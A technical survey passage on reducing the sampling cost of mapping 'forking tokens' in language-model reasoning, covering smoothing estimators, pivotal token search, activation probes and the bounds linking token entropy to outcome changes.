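Finding a fork takes far more continuations than the few hundred extra ones needed to confirm it, because the model has to finish the text many times from every position. To reduce the sampling, researchers can sample fewer continuations, sample at fewer positions, stop before the end of the text or try to predict the map without sampling. Each of these methods can miss some kinds of fork.

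### How the cost grows

Suppose the base path has $T$ tokens and a researcher samples $N$ continuations at every position. If complete texts are all about as long as the base path, a continuation adds nearly $T$ tokens at the start of the text and almost none at the end, or about $T/2$ on average. As Ko and colleagues show, the model therefore has to write about this many tokens in total:

$$\text{total tokens} \approx N \times T \times \frac{T}{2} = \frac{NT^2}{2}$$

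Doubling the number of continuations doubles the number of tokens the model must generate, but doubling the length of the text quadruples it. If the researcher samples only at $M$ evenly spaced sentence boundaries, the model generates about $NMT/2$ tokens in total.

The average reasoning text that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. With 100 continuations per position, a token-by-token map of this text would require generating about 885 million tokens, and a sentence-by-sentence map about 30 million. (The earlier figure of 840 million assumed 2,000 tokens per continuation.) After finding an important sentence in the middle of the text, a researcher can map its roughly 29 tokens by generating another 6 million. The two stages together use about 4% of the tokens needed for the full token-by-token map.

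The maps in the cliff-token study took a total of 4,047 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or three weeks on a machine with eight of them. They took this long even though the models were small and Ko and colleagues capped continuations at 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Texts | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K | 700 | 392 | 0.6 |
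| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 |

A map of an AIME solution cost about 13 times as much as a map of a school word problem, mainly because the AIME solutions were longer.

### Smoothing a map made from fewer continuations

*Forking Fast*, published in August 2026, examines how much of a large sampling budget is necessary. Bigelow and colleagues mapped answers to the 100 questions in tinyMMLU, a subset of MMLU, for two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes longer reasoning, at every sentence. With 200 continuations for each candidate token, the mapping took 1.77 billion tokens. Silico, an AI agent from the company Goodfire, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

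#### Noise and smooth curves

The earlier comparison of separate groups showed that continuations behave like independent draws, so their counts follow a multinomial distribution. The typical error should therefore be proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, so four times as many continuations should halve it. Plotted against $S$ on logarithmic axes, the error should fall along a line with a slope of −0.5. Bigelow and colleagues measured −0.49 on two questions.

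With 1,000 continuations per token, the outcome distribution also changed smoothly along the text except at a few forking points, where it jumped.

This revises an impression from the 2024 study, in which Bigelow and colleagues described GPT-3.5's changes in uncertainty as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggested. That study used 30 continuations per candidate token, few enough for sampling noise to make a smooth curve look jagged. The new results suggest that most small fluctuations in such maps are noise, not signs that the model is sensitive to every token. The large jumps remain at high sample sizes. Because the two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, the later one can't show exactly how much of GPT-3.5's apparent instability was noise.

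#### The estimator

If a curve is mostly smooth, neighbouring positions carry much the same information, and a researcher can combine their continuations. The method in *Forking Fast* does this without averaging across a fork:

1. Use PELT, the change point algorithm described earlier, to divide the text into segments.
2. At each position, pool the outcome counts from the same segment, giving nearby positions more weight than distant ones.
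3. Use cross-validation to choose the PELT cost function, the PELT penalty and how quickly the weights decline with distance.

For the second step, let $K_{u,k}$ be the number of continuations at position $u$ that reached outcome $k$, and let $G_t$ be the segment that contains position $t$. The weights follow a bell curve with a width, or bandwidth, of $b$:

$$g_u = e^{-(u-t)^2/(2b^2)} \qquad\qquad \tilde o_t(k) = \frac{\sum_{u\in G_t} g_u\,K_{u,k}}{S\,\sum_{u\in G_t} g_u}$$

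The researchers use the weighted counts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of outcome probabilities is. Without a prior, the distribution's mean is $\tilde o_t$.

Suppose a researcher samples 20 continuations at each of six positions, and 9, 12, 10, 18, 19 and 17 of them give "King Charles". With a penalty of 6, PELT puts a boundary after the third position. The raw estimate at the third position is 10/20 = 0.50. With a bandwidth of one position, the weights for the third, second and first positions are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and the smoothed estimate is 0.53. Without the boundary, smoothing would also include the higher counts from later positions and raise the estimate to 0.64, so the fork would look like a gradual rise.

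Cross-validation requires no extra sampling. The researchers divide the 20 continuations at each position into five groups of four. They fit the map to four groups, check how well it predicts the fifth, and repeat until each group has been left out once. Then they keep the settings that predict best.

#### How much it saves

Bigelow and colleagues express the benefit of smoothing as a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that an unsmoothed map would need three times as many continuations per position to be equally accurate.

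| Continuations | Llama, every token | Llama, every 4th token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helps most when the raw estimates are noisy and there are many close neighbours to pool. At 100 continuations per candidate token and a spacing of four tokens, it makes no difference.

Sampling at every token generates four times as many tokens as sampling at every fourth token, so the multiplier of 22 doesn't mean that it is the best use of a fixed token budget. With smoothing, sampling fewer continuations per position was about as accurate as sampling at fewer positions, for the same number of generated tokens. Without smoothing, wider spacing was better overall because it left more continuations for each position. Filling the gaps with straight lines added little error, since most of the curve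 was nearly flat.

#### Where smoothing fails

The averages above cover whole texts, most of which contain no fork. Bigelow and colleagues also measured accuracy within 10 tokens of each forking point. Smoothing helped there when they counted every change in total variation distance above 0.10 as a fork. At a threshold of 0.15, which left 35 questions, smoothing no longer helped. At 0.20, which left 21, the smoothed map was slightly less accurate than the raw one.

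In their discussion, they nevertheless claim a roughly fourfold saving with no loss of accuracy in identifying forks. That claim is too strong for someone looking for large forks. Some of the changes just above 0.10 may also be noise, and smoothing should do well at those positions because the true curve is flat there.

Wide spacing has a similar problem. With 30 continuations per candidate token, the error near forks rose from 0.067 at a spacing of four tokens to 0.094 at eight and 0.159 at sixteen. It stayed near 0.16 at spacings of 32 and 64, where the map effectively missed the fork.

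The method's 90% uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. On the two questions used for development, they contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, rather than 90%. This may be because pooling treats slightly different distributions as identical. The researchers recommend using only the estimates, not the intervals, so a smoothed map can be used to choose where to look but not to establish that a fork is real.

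They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Pooling without segments kept 93% to 96% of the overall improvement but blurred the forks. In one DeepSeek text, the error was 0.27 without segments and 0.009 with them. After the fork in that text, continuations stopped reaching an answer, perhaps because they ran into the length limit. Even a well-measured jump, then, may not be a decision about the answer.

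Replacing PELT's multinomial cost with least squares barely changed the smoothed map. The software bug described earlier therefore matters less when cross-validation chooses the penalty than when a researcher sets it for the wrong cost function.

All of these results come from multiple-choice questions and fairly short texts. Bigelow and colleagues developed the method on two questions from one model, then evaluated it on the rest of the data.

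### Searching by recursive subdivision

A researcher who only wants to find a fork doesn't need the whole map. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a method called pivotal token search. A pivotal token is one that changes the chance of a correct answer by at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.2. The search works like this:

1. Take the whole text as one segment, and estimate the chance of success before and after it by sampling continuations.
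2. If the chance changes by less than the threshold, discard the segment.
3. If it changes by at least the threshold and the segment is a single token, record that token as pivotal.
4. Otherwise, split the segment in two and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each half.

For example, suppose that a text has 16 tokens. The chance of "King Charles" is 0.30 until token 11 raises it to 0.80, where it stays. With a threshold of 0.2, the search proceeds as follows:

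| Tokens in the segment | Chance before | Chance after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Split |
| 1–8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Discard |
| 9–16 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Split |
| 13–16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Discard |
| 9–12 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Split |
| 9–10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Discard |
| 11–12 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Split |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Discard |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Pivotal |

Adjacent segments share endpoints, so the program should store each estimate and reuse it. The search then samples from only six points in the text (after 0, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 16 tokens) instead of all 17. The reduction is greater for longer texts. For one fork in the middle of the 4,208-token text, the search needs about 15 points. With 100 continuations from each point, the model writes about 3 million tokens instead of 885 million.

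#### Shifts that cancel

Now suppose that token 3 raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.80 and token 11 lowers it to 0.30 again. Because the chance is the same at the start and the end, the search discards the whole text and finds neither fork. *Phi-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction.

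The same report includes an example of this kind of reversal, in which GPT-4o started a competition problem with a 0.31 chance of success. The word "negative" made success likely, and a later "(a)" put it at risk again. The figures come from a full map with 529 continuations after each token, so they don't depend on the search. GPT-4o had assigned "negative" a probability of 0.31 and "(a)" only 0.12, while other, even less likely tokens hardly affected the result.

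A simple remedy is to first divide the text into short pieces, for example at sentence boundaries, and then search each piece whose endpoints differ. In the example above, starting with two eight-token pieces would reveal both forks. This search will still miss forks that cancel within a piece.

Short pieces may not solve the problem entirely. When Ko and colleagues compared only every fourth position, they found only 41% of their cliff tokens, slightly more than the 35% they found with pieces of 32 tokens. About 40% of the pieces they flagged contained no cliff token, because several small drops had added up to a large one.

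#### Noise and the choice of purpose

*Phi-4 Technical Report* claims that everything the search finds is pivotal, but this is true only if the estimates are exact. Noise can also end the search too early. Suppose a token raises the true chance from 0.40 to 0.65. With 100 continuations at each end, the measured change will fall below 0.2 about 23% of the time, and the search will discard the segment. Because the search samples from so few points, a researcher can draw many more continuations at each. With 500, the measured change in this first comparison would fall below 0.2 only about 5% of the time.

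Missing some forks mattered little for phi-4, because its developers wanted training data and only needed to find many real forks. They paired tokens that raised the chance of success with tokens that lowered it, and used the pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one output over another. In one pair, the tokens led to two valid ways of solving an equation, one of which the model handled more reliably. However, a search that missed forks whose effects cancel out would underestimate how often forks occur.

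*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested a related search on incorrect solutions by Qwen3-4B. The search looked for the point of no return, the first step from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 0.1. It came within two steps of this point in 80.4% of 818 texts, using estimates from an average of 6.6 positions per text. Each step had at least 400 tokens, so a result within two steps locates the point only roughly. The search also used the same stored estimates that defined the correct location, so its results might match that location less well if it used fresh continuations.

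### Stopping early and reusing continuations

Once an outcome is settled, sampling from later positions reveals little. The cliff-token study stopped sampling after 20 successive tokens without a success, which required 1,280 failures in a row. If the true chance of success was constant over those tokens, it was probably below about 0.2%.

The chance of success at any point is the average of the chances at a later point, taken over all the ways the text could continue. So if the chance is 0.2% now, at most 1% of continuations will ever reach a point where it is 20% or higher. This makes the rule fairly safe for finding changes in correctness, even in models that correct their own mistakes, but it would miss a later switch from one wrong answer to another. A rule that covers all answers could stop once more than 98% of continuations give the same answer, the criterion Bogdan and colleagues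 used.

Stopping the sampling early saves a smaller share of the tokens than the share of positions it skips, because continuations from late positions are short. Stopping after a fraction $f$ of the text saves $(1-f)^2$ of the tokens. Stopping halfway saves 25%, and stopping after 80% saves only 4%.

Skipping texts that probably contain no large fork can save much more. The developers of phi-4 searched only questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard for the model. Estimating that rate from ten complete answers to the example question would take about 42,000 tokens, which is negligible compared with a map. As in *Thought Anchors*, choosing questions that the model only sometimes gets right will make forks look more common than they are in ordinary use.

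A researcher can also reuse continuations. If the base path takes a token with a probability of 0.95, about 95 of 100 unforced continuations from just before that token will begin with it. Those 95 are also valid samples from just after the token, so the researcher needs only about five more to have 100 at that point. However, the estimates before and after the token then share most of their texts, so a significance test that assumes independent samples no longer applies.

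### Predicting outcomes from hidden activations

At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, and uses them to calculate the next-token probabilities. If these numbers also contain information about the eventual answer, a program might be able to estimate the outcome distribution from them without generating any continuations.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this with a linear probe, a simple predictor that calculates weighted sums of the activations. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, such a probe can be written as

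$$\hat o_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make the predicted distribution $\hat o_t$ match the one estimated by resampling. The researchers mapped ten algebra questions for Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes on some token positions, tested them on others, and measured the error with KL divergence.

| Prediction based on | KL divergence |
|---|---|
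| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Activations of Gemma-2-2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
| The most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probabilities for all answers | 1.53 |

Gemma's activations contain no direct information about Llama's state, so the Gemma probe shows how much a predictor can learn from the text alone. It did well, which means that much of the signal is in the text. Zur and colleagues interpret the Llama probe's smaller error as evidence that Llama's activations carry additional information about where the text is heading.

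An error of 0.11 is still large for locating forks. When two outcomes are equally likely, it corresponds to predicting about 72% for one of them instead of 50%. The test also held out token positions rather than whole questions. Neighbouring positions usually have similar outcome distributions, so a probe can do well by learning the maps it has already seen. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe would work on a new text.

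The same study tested steering, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards a chosen answer. In a problem about the price of a book, steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", and almost never worked afterwards. The outcome distribution shifted at the same token. But measuring how well steering worked took ten continuations per position, so this method does not avoid sampling.

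A linear probe in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) predicted the probability of future behaviours better than random guesses or the dataset average. These baselines are weak because a probe can beat them by separating easy cases from hard ones, without detecting any change within a text.

#### Probes that try to locate the failure

Subhnil and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared probes with a rule that ignores the activations and always guesses that the point of no return comes a fixed fraction of the way through the text. This rule works moderately well because that point typically came about 70% to 75% of the way through.

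On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained directly to find the point of no return did not beat the rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 texts. A second probe learned to predict the chance of success at each step. Its average error was larger than if it had always predicted zero, and it located the point of no return less accurately than the rule at both model sizes.

Training a probe only on whether each finished text was correct would take much less computation, because it requires no continuations from intermediate positions. In theory, the best prediction from such data equals the chance of success at each position, provided that the activations retain all the relevant information. In practice, the larger model's probe of this kind was inaccurate on the texts of interest. At the end of 81% of incorrect texts with a point of no return partway through, it still gave a correct answer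 a probability of at least 50%.

The activations may still contain the information despite these failures. Subhnil and colleagues estimated each chance of success from only 4 to 16 continuations, so the probes learned from noisy targets. For about half of the texts, they also took the activations meant for the final step from an earlier step. Averaging five of the probes trained to find the point of no return beat the simple rule in one of two set-ups, but no single probe in the study could replace resampling for locating a failure.

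#### One prediction for a whole text

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, predict something simpler, the chance that a new run would give the same answer. They trained a copy of the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think to estimate this from a single finished text. They used ten runs per prompt to make the training data, but the trained predictor processes the text only once.

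Its predictions were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same texts without special training, and took less than 1/10,000 of the estimated computation. Levy and colleagues also adapted a predictor to a new dataset with at most 600 further training steps. A single score could help identify which texts are worth mapping, though it can't locate a fork within them.

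### Which saving suits which purpose

The table gives approximate token counts for the 4,208-token example, with 100 continuations per position unless otherwise stated. It omits choosing positions by entropy because the risk of that method depends on how often forks occur at low-entropy tokens.

| Purpose | Suitable method | Tokens generated | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch brief as well as lasting forks | Sample at every token, with early stopping | Up to 885 million | False alarms from noise |
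| See the general shape of the map | 30 continuations at every fourth token, then smoothing | 66 million | Poor accuracy near large forks |
| Find decisive steps in long reasoning | Sample at sentence boundaries, then at the tokens of one sentence | 36 million | Forks that cancel within a sentence |
| Collect lasting forks for training | Recursive subdivision | 3 million for one fork | Forks that cancel |
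| Choose which texts to map | Ten complete answers, or a trained predictor | 42,000, or none after training | Skipping texts that do contain forks |
| Estimate outcomes while the model is writing | Probe on hidden activations | None after training | Wrong or missing fork locations |

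## What entropy can and cannot say about a fork in principle

If token entropy could locate forks, researchers could avoid nearly all the computation that a resampling map requires. Elementary probability is enough to answer part of whether it can, without an experiment. Low entropy limits how much the choice of token can matter on average, but the choice may not matter at all even when entropy is high.

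### The averaging identity

The argument starts from the earlier definition of the outcome distribution, in which the chance of each ending before a token is the weighted average of its chances after each possible token:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

In *BRIAR*, a method for training reasoning models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same property for the chance of a correct answer. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The property also holds for embeddings, judges' scores and any other quantity averaged over continuations.

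The expected rise in an outcome's probability therefore equals the expected fall. In the first head-of-state example, the chance of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.59 before the year appears. It then rises by 0.36 with probability 0.6 or falls by 0.54 with probability 0.4, so the expected rise and the expected fall are both 0.216.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this balance to test whether language models revise their beliefs rationally. A model fails the test if, for example, it tends to become surer of whatever it already believed. Outcome distributions, however, satisfy the balance by definition, so any apparent violation in a map comes from sampling noise or an error in the set-up.

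The balance disappears if a researcher selects texts by how they end. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that the average chance of success rises or stays level along texts that finish correctly. In the example, about 97% of the texts that end with "Queen Elizabeth" contain the year 2021. Across all the texts with that ending, the average chance of "Queen Elizabeth" goes from 0.59 before the year to 0.92 after it. So a steady rise across a set of correct solutions isn't evidence that their steps were unusually good.

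### The limit set by a token's own probability

Suppose the base path takes a token $w$ with probability $q$, and let $r$ be the average outcome distribution over all the other tokens. The identity becomes $o_t = q\,o_{t,w} + (1-q)\,r$, and subtracting it from $o_{t,w}$ gives

$$o_{t,w} - o_t = (1-q)\,(o_{t,w} - r)$$

Total variation distance (TV) is never more than 1, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(o_t,\, o_{t,w}) = (1-q)\;\mathrm{TV}(o_{t,w},\, r) \;\le\; 1-q$$

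This limit made many of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens doubtful. For example, a shift of 0.3 requires a token with a probability of 0.7 or less. But a low probability does not guarantee any shift, since a rare synonym can have a probability of 0.01 and cause none.

The same limit applies to a whole sentence if $q$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A sentence of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of 0.74. It can shift the outcome by up to 0.26, although no single token can shift it by more than 0.01.

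The identity also gives an upper limit on how often a model would write text that a researcher inserted. No term in the average is negative, so the chance of an outcome before a token is at least the token's probability $q$ times the chance of that outcome after it. In Rios-Sialer's stories, adding "his partner" to the opening raised the share of male nurses from 2.3% to 86.7%. If the sampling settings were the same, the model would write "his partner" there at most 0.023/0.867 = 2.7% of the time, subject to the sampling error in 201 stories.

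The limit on KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Rios-Sialer uses the divergence of the distribution after the token from the one before it, which is at most $-\ln q$, the token's *surprisal*. Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) restates Levy's 2008 theorem that a word's surprisal equals the KL divergence of a reader's beliefs about the sentence's meaning after the word from those before it. The theorem assumes that each meaning can be expressed in only one way. Many different texts end in "King Charles", so surprisal is only an upper limit on the divergence between distributions over outcomes.

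Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, express surprisal as the sum of the change in beliefs about some feature of the sentence and a remainder that is never negative. They compare "The dog chased the cat" with "The dog chased the table". The last word changes a reader's beliefs about the sentence's grammar by a similar amount in both, but "table" is much more surprising. Similarly, an improbable token in a model's text may change only the wording.

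The opposite order, which *Thought Anchors* uses, has no such limit. Even a token with a probability of 0.99 gets an infinite score if it rules out an answer that had a 1% chance.

### The limit set by entropy

Entropy describes the whole set of tokens the model could pick, so the matching measure of importance has to average over them too. This measure is the mutual information between the token and the outcome:

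$$I_t = H(o_t) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, H(o_{t,w})$$

Here $H(o)$ is the entropy of an outcome distribution, so $I_t$ measures how much, on average, picking the next token reduces uncertainty about the ending. It also equals the average KL divergence of $o_{t,w}$ from $o_t$. *IAPO* (2026) uses the same quantity in training to score how much each token contributes to the final answer.

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the outcome by as much as knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the token. That second reduction can't exceed the uncertainty there was about the token in the first place. Therefore

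$$I_t \le H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the token entropy. Entropy is thus a ceiling on the expected shift, and the actual shift can be anywhere between zero and that ceiling.

Three positions with two possible outcomes illustrate this. "Decisive" means one token always leads to "Queen Elizabeth" and the other always to "King Charles".

| Choice at the position | Token entropy (nats) | Information about the outcome (nats) | Average movement (total variation) |
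|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms, 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Two decisive words, 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Two decisive words, 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the outcome distribution before the token is also 90/10, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. The outcome is certain after either token, so the token removes all 0.325 nats.

Ranking these positions by entropy puts the synonyms above the 90/10 choice, although only the 90/10 choice is a fork. The cut-off of 0.672 nats used by Wang and colleagues would keep the synonyms and discard the fork. With only two candidates, a position passes that cut-off only if the less likely token has a probability of about 40% or more, so even a decisive 65/35 choice would fail.

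By the $1-q$ limit, the average movement is at most $\sum_w p(w)\,(1-p(w))$, the fork probability that Zhao and colleagues use. This bound is in units of probability and is never larger than the entropy in nats. For the 90/10 choice, it is 0.18, which is exactly the average movement. But it is 0.50 for the synonyms, so it can't show that they are harmless either.

### Entropy that has nothing to do with the outcome

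The ceiling is usually loose, as we can see by adding up the information over a whole text. By the chain rule for mutual information, which *IAPO* also uses, the tokens' contributions add up on average to the initial uncertainty about the outcome, which is at most 0.693 nats when there are two outcomes.

The total token entropy is far larger. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, found an average of 0.45 nats per token when R1-Distill-1.5B, a small distilled reasoning model, solved MATH-500 problems. At that rate, a 300-token text has 135 nats of entropy, and more than 99% of it can't be information about a two-way outcome. The few positions that decide the outcome may still have high entropy, but so will many other positions that don't decide the outcome.

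Papamichalis and Ruane trace some of this entropy to connectives and formatting, which they call *scaffold*. All other tokens are *content*. If $s$ is the total probability of scaffold tokens at a position, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next, $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which one, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty about which content token comes next if the model writes one. In a constructed example, the model may or may not start a sentence with a connective, and several connectives are possible, but the content is almost decided ($H^C$ = 0.08 nats). At another position, scaffold tokens play little part and the content is uncertain ($H^C$ = 1.34 nats). Yet total entropy is higher at the first position.

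In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, scaffold choices accounted for between 26% and 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. Excluding connectives wouldn't solve the problem. In R1-Distill-1.5B, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it, so connectives aren't interchangeable, although this doesn't show that they affect the final answer.

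Some entropy reflects differences in reasoning that don't affect the answer. Among successful solutions, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes variety in mathematical strategy from variety in how solutions carry out the same strategy. If two strategies always succeed, the choice between them gives no information about correctness, but a researcher who records strategy as the outcome would find a fork at the token where they diverge. The token's entropy is the same whichever outcome the researcher records.

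Entropy can also stay high after the outcome is settled. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that has nearly reached its answer and is choosing how to phrase another check, such as "Wait, should I re-check...?" The information a token carries about the outcome can't exceed the remaining uncertainty, $H(o_t)$, which a researcher needs continuations to estimate. If 99% of continuations give one answer and 1% give another, all the remaining tokens together carry 0.056 nats on average, however many ways there are to phrase the check.

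### Rare tokens where entropy is low

The entropy limit is an average over possible tokens, so it doesn't rule out a large shift in one text. Suppose the choice between two tokens decides the outcome, and their probabilities are 99% and 1%. The entropy of that choice is only 0.056 nats. The outcome distribution moves by 0.01 in 99 texts out of 100 and by 0.99 in the remaining one.

To explain why one finished text went wrong, it therefore makes sense to look at the probability of each token as well as the entropy at each position. The two criteria can select very different tokens. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability with the 1% with the highest entropy. The low-probability tokens often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", while the high-entropy tokens were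 mostly terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting symbols such as line breaks. The comparison doesn't test which tokens changed the answer.

Both limits apply only when the model samples the token, not when someone forces one into the text. The word "coconut" in the earlier story about Billy may have a probability of one in a million, so it adds almost nothing to the entropy, but forcing it could still change the rest of the story.

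The 5% cut-off that Bigelow and colleagues use for alternatives restores a guarantee that any fork under their definition has an entropy of at least 0.198 nats on a greedy path. That is the entropy of a 95/5 split, and a more even split or additional candidates can only raise it. A researcher could therefore skip every position below that value without missing a fork. The cut-off of 0.672 nats is more than three times as high, so skipping positions below it could miss forks. The guarantee also fails on sampled paths, where the token on the path may itself have a probability below 5%.

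### Using the same settings for both measurements

The probabilities used to calculate these limits must come from the same sampling settings as the continuations. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Under those settings, a choice that is 90/10 at temperature 1 becomes 97.5/2.5, and top-p then removes the rarer token. The fork no longer exists, but the entropy of the unadjusted probabilities is still 0.325 nats.

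That mismatch only makes the ceiling too high, since lowering the temperature or discarding the least likely tokens never increases entropy. The reverse mismatch can make it too low. If a researcher computes entropy after truncation but samples continuations at temperature 1 without truncation, the entropy can be zero at a position where the outcome forks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, avoid both problems by sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.

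Lowering the temperature makes rare tokens rarer, which raises their $1-q$ limit. At temperature 0.6 without truncation, the less likely token in the example has a probability of 0.025 instead of 0.10. It can then move the outcome by as much as 0.975, compared with 0.90 at the unadjusted probability.

Many interfaces return only the most probable tokens, and Chen and colleagues compute entropy from only the top 20. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) treats all the missing probability as a single "other" token and notes that the result is probably slightly too low. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives a formula for the missing entropy, which is $1-m$ times the entropy among the unlisted tokens, where $m$ is the total probability of the listed tokens. When 1% of the probability is spread over 100,000 unlisted tokens, the estimate is at most 0.115 nats too low. But if a story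 is about to name a character and half the probability is spread evenly over 100 unlisted names, the estimate is 2.3 nats too low.

Tokenization must match as well. One model may write "2021" as a single token, while another writes it digit by digit. For the second model, the choice between 2021 and 2024 happens at the last digit, so the entropy before the first digit may be close to zero. Similarly, a shift across a whole sentence can exceed the entropy at the sentence's first token, because the later tokens add entropy of their own.

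### Small shifts that add up

The probability of an outcome can change greatly without a fork at any one token. Suppose that at each of 300 positions the model has a 1% chance of writing something that irreversibly switches the answer from "King Charles" to "Queen Elizabeth". The entropy at each position is 0.056 nats, so an entropy filter would discard them all. Only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of texts avoid the switch. Along one of those texts, the chance of "King Charles" climbs from 5% to 100%, and no single token raises it by more than one percentage point. The survival analysis described earlier is designed to measure this kind of accumulated risk.

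Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the total movement. Let $V$ be the chance of a correct answer at the start and $A_t$ the change in that chance at step $t$. Because the expected change at every step is zero, the products of changes at different steps average out to zero, and the expected squares add up to

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[A_t^2\big] = V(1-V) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

For a question that the model gets right half the time, 100 shifts of 0.05 could make up this whole total, and none of them would pass a threshold of 0.1. The formula also limits how common large forks can be. Texts sampled for such a question can average at most 25 true shifts of 0.1 or more, or about six of 0.2 or more. If the model is right 90% of the time, the limit for shifts of 0.2 or more falls to an average of 2.25 per text.

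## Entropy and resampling compared on the same text

Researchers have to measure entropy and outcomes at the same positions in real text to learn how many high-entropy positions decide the answer and how many are choices between synonyms. They can't work this out by arithmetic.

### Why entropy became the stand-in

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at temperature 1, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. About half the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. Most tokens in a reasoning text are nearly determined by the preceding text, and the uncertainty is concentrated at a minority of them.

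They then ranked the words that appeared more than 100 times by average entropy. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" came near the top, while word endings and pieces of code or formulas came near the bottom. The ranking shows which words tend to appear at uncertain positions. The top words suggest forks in the reasoning, but the ranking doesn't show whether a different word at those positions would change the answer.

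Two further experiments measured accuracy. In one, the researchers used one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at the high-entropy positions. Raising it hurt accuracy much more at the low-entropy positions, where it could make the model write nonsense. The two groups therefore respond differently to randomness, but this doesn't show that low-entropy tokens are unimportant, since the damage came from replacing them with improbable ones. Raising the temperature of the low-entropy group also affects four times as many tokens.

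In the other experiment, which made the paper influential, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The algorithm gives every token in a solution the same credit, based on whether the final answer was correct. One version used all tokens in the update, and the other used only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch.

| Model | Six-benchmark average: all tokens | Top fifth only | AIME 2025: all tokens | Top fifth only |
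|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on the other four fifths of the tokens markedly reduced performance. Wang and colleagues think that the high-entropy tokens determine the direction of the reasoning, and that training on them works because it preserves exploration.

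Neither experiment resamples from individual positions, so neither can identify a token that decides an answer. The training result can also be partly explained more simply by the size of the updates. If the model gave a token a probability of $p$, the update to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so near-certain tokens contribute almost nothing to training, whether or not the answer depends on them. The model can learn to behave differently at high-entropy tokens, and the result could still hold if some of these were harmless synonyms.

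The result is also less settled outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Training on the top fifth of tokens again worked better than training on all of them, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers call this evidence less convincing.

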